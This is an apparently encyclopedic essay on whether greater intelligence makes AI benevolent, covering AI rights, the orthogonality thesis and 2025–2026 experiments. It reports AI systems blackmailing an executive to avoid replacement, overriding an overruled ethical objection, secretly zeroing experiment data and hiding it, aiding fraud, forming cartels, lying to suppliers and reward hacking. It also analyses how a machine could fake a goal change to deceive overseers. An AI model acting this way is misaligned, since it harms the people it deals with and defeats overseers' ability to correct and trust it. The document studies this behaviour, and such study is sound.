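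The right to make contracts is different because both sides gain from using it. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not help, since after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary bargain, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 bargains are worth 5,001, more than the 5,000 a side could get from a successful attack.

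Property rights make these bargains worthwhile for the AI, since the company could otherwise take what the AI earned. The right to sue stops people from dictating terms by threatening to destroy it. These rights would also give the AI something to lose. Courts could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, much as they can with a dishonest lawyer. They could match the penalty to the offence, which is impossible when the only penalty is deletion and the AI expects deletion anyway.

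Copying remains a problem because identical AIs with the same goals might act as one, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein treated all AIs as a single player. They would not give AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them. They also opposed rights to self-improvement and comprehensive privacy, because people need to be able to judge how powerful the AIs are. AIs might have to keep records of how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their software. The fine for breaking such a rule would depend on how much the offence helped the AI become ungovernable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

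There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cited research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies that linked trade with peace as studies that found the opposite. But all this evidence is about humans, and usually both sides could do each other serious harm.

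### Problems with the case for rights

The figure of 1,667 bargains holds only if a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein wrote that discounting would in general just mean more bargains, but this is true only for a very patient agent. With a discount factor of δ per bargain, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so an attack is better no matter how many bargains remain. The argument could still work if bargains were very frequent, because an agent that made thousands a day would hardly discount the next one.

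The AI also must not know when the bargains will end. If it expected only 1,000 more bargains before people had nothing left to offer, trade would be worth at most 3,000 to it. Whether trade can last long enough depends partly on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein thought an AI short of computer chips might keep hiring people to save chips for its most valuable work. But an AI short of energy would want the energy that keeps people alive.

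Even with trade, the two sides could end up in a war that neither wants, because a side that trades while the other attacks still gets nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 20,000, a chance of just over 6% is enough. Salib and Goldstein thought that granting rights could build this trust by showing that people intended to cooperate.

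In *44*, an interview with Salib on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose without any new rights. Most purchases are too small to justify a lawsuit, and companies behave well largely because customers can complain in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but thought it works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Reputation would also give an AI little protection from its owner, who could lawfully empty its digital wallet.

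Rights might also make an AI more dangerous. It could trade peacefully for years, use the profits to become stronger and attack when people could no longer resist. Without rights, it might have attacked earlier, when people still had some chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein accepted that this could happen but expected rights to reduce the risk overall, because in their model conflict is practically certain if AIs have no rights. That is a strong assumption, and if people could control such an AI by other means, giving it property rights would only add to the danger.

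The proposal is least useful against the machine Bostrom described in 1996. When Filan pointed out that there is no prisoner's dilemma if one side knows it can win, Salib agreed that the proposal works only if the AI is not too strong. Salib and Goldstein wrote that if the first AIs people consider for rights can already overpower humanity while losing little, "We are dead either way." They did not think every superintelligence would be this powerful, since even a very capable one might lose something in a war or still want human labour. The rights they propose are therefore a way to deal with machines that people can still hurt, and perhaps to keep those machines from becoming too powerful to hurt.

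### How machines could keep the law and leave people out

Hanson hopes that if no single machine can overpower the rest, they will enforce a common law that also protects people. The machines would have reason to want some law, because fighting each other would waste resources. But they could protect each other's property without protecting anyone else's.

Suppose ten equally strong machines each hold 9% of the world's resources and people hold the other 10%. If one machine seized everything people own, it would hold 19%, about twice as much as any rival. The other nine would have good reason to prevent this, even if they cared nothing about people.

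If all ten agreed to divide the human share equally, each would end up with 10%. None would gain on its rivals, so they would lose their main reason to intervene. A machine that defended people would have to fight the other nine and give up its share of the takings. Rivalry between machines therefore protects people much better against a machine acting alone than against a coalition.

The machines might still hold back if they feared that breaking the law once would weaken it for everyone. Suppose they might turn on each other after the seizure, and each would then lose half of what it held. Each machine would risk 5 points to gain 1, so it would leave people alone if it put the chance of such a conflict above 20%. If people held only 1% of the world's resources, each machine would gain just a tenth of a point, and a chance above 2% would be enough to deter it. People might therefore be safer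 with a small share than with a large one, as long as it was enough to live on.

Weaker machines would have the most to fear. If strong machines can take from people because people are weak, they could take from the weakest machine next. But a coalition of machines could calm that fear by keeping to a firm rule of taking only from humans. This would be easier if the machines were copies of one another or shared the values of a common ancestor, as Bostrom suggested. They would not need to discuss the rule if each could work out what the others would do.

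If human and machine property were thoroughly mixed, with machines lending money to people and owning shares in the same companies, machines could not cancel people's property rights without losing some of their own wealth. Portugal's experience with the Inquisition suggests that this might give people only limited protection. According to a historian whom Salib and Goldstein quote, the Inquisition arrested many wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to prisoners, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. The persecution did great damage to Portugal's economy, but the Inquisition carried on because it was largely autonomous and kept what it took.

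## Whether greater intelligence would bring better motives

Courts, rivals and customers restrain a machine only while it has something to fear or gain from them. An optimist can reply that a superintelligence would not need restraining, because intelligence improves an agent's goals as well as its skill at achieving them. Pinker's escalator of reason is a version of this claim about people. If the claim also held for machines, it would help most with a machine that nobody can punish, since deterrence is weakest there.

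### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people well:

- Treating them well pays.
- Having a lasting disposition to treat them well pays, so the agent acquires one.
- The agent comes to value their welfare for itself, which is *intrinsic benevolence*.

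They concluded that none of these is reliable for a highly intelligent machine unless its makers deliberately design it to be benevolent.

The first route is the instrumental benevolence of Hall's honest traders. Fox argued in *Benevolence*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry, that such benevolence protects people only while they are roughly as powerful as the machine.

The second route looks more promising because a disposition might outlast the conditions that made it useful. Suppose a merchant earns 100 a year from honest deals and another 20 from cheating when it is safe. If his partners could see that he would never cheat, they would trust him with bigger deals and he would earn 150, so he gains by becoming honest by nature. If he later grows too powerful to need partners, his honesty costs him 20 a year and brings in nothing, but he probably stays honest because it is by then part of his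 character.

A machine that can edit itself could delete the disposition at that point. It would keep the disposition only if honesty had become one of its final goals, so the second route depends on the third.

People sometimes start helping others for their own advantage and end up caring about them, an idea Fox traced to Immanuel Kant. Fox thought a powerful machine was unlikely to change in this way because, as Omohundro argued, an agent judges a proposed new goal by the goals it already has.

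The machine might also start out with a benevolent goal by luck. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk on the paper in which Fox argued against this. People can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complicated goals would lead to a world without them. This is a good reason not to pick a goal at random, but developers don't plan to do that. A darts player hits the bullseye far more often than its share of the board would suggest. Developers' chance of giving the machine a benevolent goal likewise depends on their skill, and the number of possible goals is little evidence of that.

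### Cannon's reply

Lincoln Cannon agreed with Fox that people should engineer benevolence carefully and not wait for it to appear, but he questioned several of the arguments.

Fox had used the human treatment of horses to show how little instrumental benevolence protects a much weaker party. Cannon pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement, which does show that people can care about creatures that cannot punish them. But campaigners mostly help animals out of sympathy, so the movement is evidence for the third route, and only in beings that already have sympathy.

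He also asked whether a machine could succeed at winning wars, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the world in which those goals make sense. Making money requires an economy, and curing cancer requires patients. This argument applies to goals that involve people, but not to one like calculating the digits of pi. Even where it applies, it guarantees people very little. A machine with the goal of curing as many cancers as possible would need patients, but it would not need them to be free, and keeping them ill might even serve its goal.

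Cannon's third objection was that existing minds and programs have competing goals and adjust to their circumstances, so a machine stuck with one goal might not count as superintelligent. However, a machine can adjust its behaviour without changing its final goal, as a chess program does when it revises its plans after every move but still plays to win.

A machine with several competing goals, none of which clearly takes priority, has no fixed standard for rejecting changes to them. Its goals could drift, as human goals do, but this argument gives no reason to expect them to drift towards kindness.

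### What the orthogonality thesis says

Fox and Shulman's conclusion fits the more general orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. He argued that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

The idea resembles a view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Two people may both believe that a bridge is about to collapse, but the one who wants to cross safely turns back, while a saboteur who wants it to fall stays to watch. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without wanting to act on any of them.

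Bostrom argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

- A strong enough desire could override whatever motivation the moral beliefs supplied.
- A machine could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate.
- A machine could be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and still pursue a goal effectively.

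Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from a richer notion of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at planning, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a machine will do.

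The thesis has exceptions, which is why Bostrom wrote "more or less". Armstrong called it false if taken literally in *General Purpose Intelligence*. A machine whose goal is to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. He defended a narrower version that excludes such cases.

He spelled out what someone who rejects the thesis has to believe. They must believe that for some goal, such as maximising paperclips, no society could build an efficient machine with that goal, even with a million years and every incentive to try. They must also believe that the society could not pursue the goal itself, because a society can be seen as an intelligent system too. Yet people who faced destruction unless they made paperclips would presumably make a great many.

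Armstrong's other main argument concerns *oracles*, superintelligent machines that only answer questions. If an oracle could accurately predict the results of any plan, a much simpler machine could ask it which of a thousand plans would produce the most paperclips, and then carry out that plan. Together they would form a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. Anyone who denies this is possible has to explain why the oracle's predictions would stop working when the questioner has the wrong goal. The oracle could refuse to help only if it had goals of its own.

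### What the thesis leaves open

These arguments are about which motives a superintelligence could have. If people built 1,000 superintelligences and all of them turned out kind, the orthogonality thesis would still be true as long as an unkind one had been possible. It would also be true if all 1,000 turned out hostile.

The thesis therefore contradicts the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but leaves open whether one would probably be good or bad. Bostrom noted that it also doesn't imply that giving a machine any particular goal would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says only that a system's intelligence "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals".

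Bostrom thought it was probably technically easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This prediction about engineering could be wrong even if the thesis is right.

### Moral truth and motivation

Some philosophers have tried to show that a superintelligence would have to be good. The clearest argument comes from Olle Häggström, a mathematician who does not himself dismiss the risk. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), sets it out roughly as follows:

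1. Some moral claims are objectively true (*moral realism*).
2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (*moral internalism*).
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

None of the premises is a fringe view. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism.

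*Against Coercion* (2026) similarly concludes that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them, and an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also says that moral agents can break moral rules, unlike physical laws. A superintelligence that knew the rules could presumably break them too.

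Many internalists accept only a weaker version of the third premise, in which moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even if moral judgement did motivate a machine, the motive might be too weak to affect what it does. A machine motivated by moral judgement to spare people would still use their atoms to make paperclips if its desire for paperclips were 100 times stronger.

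In his main reply, Dung grants the strong version of internalism. He gives the example of an amoralist, such as an ethics professor who writes excellent papers about what people ought to do but feels no inclination to do it. Strong internalists accept that someone could behave like this, but they say that the professor only uses the words and does not really *judge* that stealing is wrong. In the same way, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but this would not make it any less dangerous.

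The premise defines what counts as a moral judgement. That definition cannot make a machine behave well, just as defining a bachelor as an unmarried man does not prevent bachelors from marrying.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also object to the orthogonality thesis. They argue that people can ask whether their goals are worthwhile, and that a superintelligence should be at least as good as people at everything they can do. It should therefore be able to see that paperclips are not worth destroying the world for. Dung agrees that it would have this ability but says it might have no motive to use it. If it wants only paperclips, replacing that goal would normally mean fewer paperclips.

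This reply assumes that the machine has a definite final goal. People often do not, and they sometimes choose to change what they value. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake later. Dung answers that human final goals might be basic drives, such as the need to eat and breathe, which people don't give up through reasoning. Humans would then have fixed final goals, as the machine is assumed to, but those goals would be only a small part of human motivation. A machine with vague or conflicting goals could be more open to moral argument than the paperclip example suggests, and probably to bad arguments as well.

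### Whether full understanding includes caring

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce questions the definition of intelligence. He argues that a sociopath who knows that a victim is suffering and doesn't care has an incomplete understanding, because knowing that someone is in pain is different from knowing what that pain is like. He therefore doesn't accept the sociopath as proof that understanding and kindness are separate.

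People with *mirror-touch synaesthesia* feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a far more powerful form of this ability, able to grasp every creature's experience at least as well as the creature does. It could not wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel the pain as its own. On this view, selfishness rests on a factual mistake. Each person seems to themselves to be the centre of the world because evolution favoured animals that saw things that way, and a mind that corrected its errors would stop seeing things that way.

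Gordon Worley, commenting on the essay, objected that Pearce assumes machines would understand others as humans do, with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. A machine might predict exactly how someone will react to an injury without feeling anything. Pearce allows that a machine with no experiences could be extremely powerful and either helpful or harmful. A defender of his view replied to Worley that such a machine could take over the world but would lack full-spectrum intelligence. If so, Pearce's argument has little bearing on the machines that people fear.

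Even a machine that felt people's pain might not be safe. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, an email to the Extropians list, Bostrom (1997) considered a machine that understands its own workings completely and can rewire them at will. If it worked only for the pleasure of a reward, it would switch the pleasure on directly, which is called wireheading. A machine that spared people only because their pain hurt it could likewise switch off the synaesthesia that made it feel that pain. Bostrom's solution was to give such a machine a goal in the outside world. People would be safe with it only if it cared about their welfare and not just about how their suffering feels to it.

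### Changing goals to win trust

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, described an exception to Omohundro's rule that a machine protects its goals. If others can see a machine's goal, the machine may advance that goal more by replacing it with one they like.

Their story begins with a machine that cares only about paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes. It later gives a third of the weight to human flourishing. When it becomes strong enough to do whatever it likes, it leaves people alone, because it no longer wants to harm them. This would be the lasting disposition that Fox and Shulman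 doubted.

An example with invented numbers shows when the machine would benefit from changing its goal. Suppose it will make 1,000 paperclips if it survives with its original goal, and 500 if it gives half its effort to people.

| Choice | Chance of survival | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Weak machine keeps its goal | 10% | 100 |
| Weak machine changes its goal | 80% | 400 |
| Weak machine fakes the change successfully | 80% | 800 |
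| Strong machine keeps its goal | 95% | 950 |
| Strong machine changes its goal | 100% | 500 |

A weak machine does better to change its goals, but Miller and colleagues accept that a machine that is by far the most powerful agent around has no reason to change its goals to please others. They therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Their examples count only against the strong version, in which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each combination need only have some environment that suits it.

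For people to benefit, the machine would have to change its goals while it was still weak, and people would have to be able to check that the change was real. They would need to check because, as the third row of the table shows, a successful fake is worth twice as much to the machine as an honest change. The machine might also plant hidden code that later restores its old goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that even current systems remain hard to interpret, and that a system with bad goals could have good reason to hide them.

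A goal adopted for bargaining need not be kind. A machine could make itself insist on 80% of any sum it has to share, so that others give way. It could also adopt a strong wish to carry out its threats, which would make it a better blackmailer.

A machine that starts out kind might also bargain its kindness away later. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, with each adopting both goals. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the lost paperclips, so the first machine ends up hating the paperclips it was built to make. A concern for human welfare could disappear in the same way. To prevent this, the machine would have to bind itself to reject any later change that was worse by its original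 standard, which would preserve its original goal even if that goal was making paperclips.

Miller and colleagues expect that if many equally advanced machines had to compete hard to survive, they would give up nearly all their original goals in favour of whatever best influenced the others. Cannon hoped that evolutionary pressure would push superintelligences towards benevolence, as he thinks it has pushed humans. Such competition might well make machines trustworthy to each other, but it would make them trustworthy to people only if people were still worth bargaining with.

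### Whether good motives are likely

Even if intelligence does not guarantee goodness, it could usually lead to it. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung reports that Railton drew partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If the two kinds of learning are linked, a machine with broad intelligence might have a moral sensitivity that nobody could remove without damaging its other abilities.

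Dung mentions an anecdotal version of this argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of those scientists, like Einstein, were Jewish and did not need special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who was an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme.

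Dung replies to Railton that moral skill is not the same as moral motivation. A confidence trickster, for example, needs to know what honest people expect in order to deceive them. Bostrom (1998) similarly wrote in an email to Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and "right", but that its builders would also have to give it a strong desire to live by that morality.

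*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic to separate intelligence from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about organisms, but it implies only that intelligence comes with some values. Those values may not include the welfare of others, just as a tiger's do not include the welfare of deer.

Dung argues that under current training methods, a system's goals are largely independent of its abilities. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward, which its developers can attach to almost anything. Game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles endlessly, pursuing a pointless aim with great skill. Dung admits that nobody knows whether this independence extends to the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have. Perhaps only certain rewards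 can teach all of those abilities. He also says that the argument may not cover systems trained in other ways.

Optimists have some newer evidence from language models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites research in which these models showed consistently good moral understanding, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on machines in science fiction, concludes that its results appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because common sense seems to come with general ability.

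Results like these cannot refute a claim about what is possible, but they make one old fear less plausible: that a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips would fail to realise that its owner did not want the Earth destroyed. However, the benchmark mostly concerns understanding. In its analysis of why fictional machines make bad decisions, misread instructions account for 14.8% of cases and a lack of empathy for 0.5%. Common sense does a lot to prevent misreading, but a machine may understand its instructions perfectly and still not care about them.

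### A true morality might not favour people

Even if, as optimists expect, every sufficiently intelligent machine discovers the true morality and follows it, people would be safe only if that morality protected them. In 1996 Bostrom listed moral convergence as one of three ways a bad machine could arise, because he could imagine it leading machines to harm people.

Two years later Bostrom argued about this with Yudkowsky, who is now known mainly for warning that AI could kill everyone. At the time, Yudkowsky thought it would be deeply immoral to make sure that a superintelligence was kind to humans, and compared doing so to torturing children to death. Bostrom replied that even if favouring human survival was slightly immoral, people should do it "simply because we want to survive". He also argued on moral grounds that the universe has enough resources to spare some for people, and that if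 human life turned out to have great moral value, a machine that had destroyed it would have done something far worse than Hitler did.

Pearce's benevolent superintelligence raises the same problem. In slides titled *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he compares it to the Jain monks who sweep the path ahead of them to avoid crushing insects, and says it would weigh every point of view impartially, including a bumblebee's. People kill billions of animals every year for food, and Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue in their present form. He suggests that it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". Many people would regard that as being killed and replaced.

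If a machine reached such a conclusion, people would find it hard to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could surpass human thinkers in ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. Dung writes that if human extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. In 1998, by contrast, Bostrom suggested building in a rule that let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants override the machine's other laws.

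## Whether more capable AI systems cheat and coerce less

If, as optimists argue, intelligence makes crime and coercion poor ways to get things, AI systems should cheat, exploit and threaten less as they become more capable. Researchers can test this prediction without building a superintelligence. Since 2025, they have given language models many chances to misbehave in these ways, mostly in simulations.

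### Economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether models become more generous when they reason before answering. In one test, a *public goods game*, each of four players either keeps an endowment or puts it into a shared fund, which is doubled and split equally among them. If each player starts with 100 points, a player who contributes gets back only 50 from their own contribution. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

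GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a built-in reasoning stage, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it reason through 15 steps before deciding, it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

They then compared four pairs of models, each pair from one developer, and ran 100 trials of each game with each model. The first figure in each cell is for the model without reasoning, and the second is for the model with reasoning.

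| Pair | Share given away as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning model was less generous in all twelve comparisons. The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because it tests the same model with reasoning off and on, while the other developers' models may differ in more than reasoning. The drop in generosity in that row was fairly small. Even the least generous reasoning model gave away about as much in the dictator game as people do on average.

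This experiment may not count against the optimists, because Hall's claim was about repeated dealings, where cooperating can benefit the cooperator. In a single round with strangers, contributing never leaves the contributor better off, and even Hall would not expect a purely selfish machine to do it. The experiment mainly shows that reasoning can reduce generosity that brings no return.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall. A player with foresight should have avoided this, but the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 did not know how many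 rounds of cooperation it could lose.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their models more information in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Each copy also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or fine each other and one whose members could not. The researchers counted a copy as a *free rider* in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer.

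| Model | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the figures are averages of five runs. The four models without reasoning never free-rode. The worst free rider, o1-mini, usually joined the group without fines. In one example, its written reasoning was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

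The three o3-mini rows best isolate the effect of reasoning, since only the effort setting changes between them. Average contributions rose with effort, but at high effort the copies split, with 66% of choices at 15 tokens or more and 30% at five or fewer. They also fined each other heavily and ended up with 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or fined anyone. There was only one run at high effort, so this could easily be a fluke.

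Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also reshuffled the players' labels every round, so a cheat could not get a bad reputation. Hall expected honest machines to find each other by keeping track of their partners, which the reshuffling prevented.

Models that reasoned more usually cooperated less in these two experiments, the opposite of what Proto and colleagues found among students. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, and reasoning before answering is only one part of intelligence.

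### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on coercion. A model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. The company was abandoning the goal assigned to the model, and an executive was about to replace the model. The model came across both facts, as well as information that could embarrass the executive.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. Sluijs's summary of the study gives 100 runs per model and a rate of 12% for Llama 4 Maverick.

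These figures do not fit the prediction that more capable models threaten less, since two of the strongest models had the highest rates. They also do not show that more capable models threaten more. As The Decoder pointed out, Anthropic had tailored the scenario to its own models, so other models might have reacted more strongly to a different story. GPT-4.1, which answers without a reasoning stage, also had almost the same rate as DeepSeek-R1, which has one.

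The main criticism is that the scenario left the models few alternatives. NDTV described their options as binary. According to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, the researchers themselves noted that a model in a real company could try many other things first, such as making an ethical argument to the people in charge.

Hall argues that a capable machine avoids force because it has better tools. The experiment took those tools away, so it cannot test this argument. It tests whether a model will refuse to coerce anyone even when nothing else works. The model was in the same position as the machine with nothing to lose in Shulman's calculation. A fairer test would offer a lawful method that works but takes skill, and measure whether more capable models use it more often.

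*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It could have improved the code or dropped the matter. We can't estimate a rate from a single case, and public shaming is far milder than violence, but the case suggests that an agent might turn to coercion even when it has alternatives.

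Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour by later Claude models in the original blackmail scenarios. These models are more capable than Claude Opus 4, so the result fits the optimistic prediction that more capable systems behave better. But Anthropic had also worked on the problem after finding it, which could explain the improvement.

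Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures. In one scenario, a model running experiments for a fictional AI laboratory had objected to one of them on ethical grounds, and its manager had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the model interfered without permission.

| Model | Interfered and disclosed it | Interfered secretly |
|---|---|---|
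| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |

In one of the secret cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It admitted this only when the manager asked direct questions.

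The four versions of Claude Opus show no steady trend. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models. They had also refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have raised the rates for those two.

In their fraud scenario, a dishonest company founder who had taken $35,000 before closing his business asked GPT-5.5 to help tell the investors how much money was left. In one run, the model sent the misleading notices and later removed the payment from the records, but refused to forge board approval for it. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then disobeyed the founder by warning the investors. The model's ability was the same in all three runs, so something else must explain the differences.

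### Simulated shops

Business is closer to what Hall had in mind, because a trader can do well honestly. The San Francisco company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business. According to TechFeed, the second version gives the model $500 and a simulated year to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. The model's score is its final bank balance.

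Several versions of Claude have taken the test. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Opus 4.6 also formed a price cartel when it competed against other models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a later model that earned less and behaved better, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs) describes a return to the earlier bad behaviour. The news tracker Distill Intelligence says Fable 5 underperformed as a business. Opus 5 then set a record.

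| Model | Business results | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $8,000 | Deceived others, formed a cartel |
| Opus 4.8 | Worse than earlier models | No deception found, fewer cartels |
| Fable 5 | Underperformed | Lied to a supplier, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations |
| Opus 5 | About $11,200 | Invented competitors' quotes, broke truces |

For three of these four models, higher profit went with more deception. The exception, Fable 5, misbehaved without earning much. Dishonesty may have helped the more profitable models, but it was not enough to make a model profitable.

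The results differ in the competitive version of the test, called the Arena, where the models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. TechFeed reported that in a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200. Across all runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one. So the winner broke far fewer truces than the runner-up, but it was not always honest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

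TechRepublic also reported that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. The score counted only money, so a lie that no customer, supplier or rival noticed did not lower it.

According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models knew they were in a simulation. A model that lies to an imaginary supplier might deal honestly with a real one, just as someone who bluffs at poker is not necessarily a fraud. Andon's co-founder doubted the comparison with people playing a game, because it is less clear that models reliably distinguish simulation from reality.

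### Cheating on tasks

A model can also cheat the people who set it a task. *Reward hacking* means getting credit by exploiting how someone checks the work, for example by altering the test that a program has to pass. It is usually not a crime, but it is a small-scale way of taking a reward without earning it.

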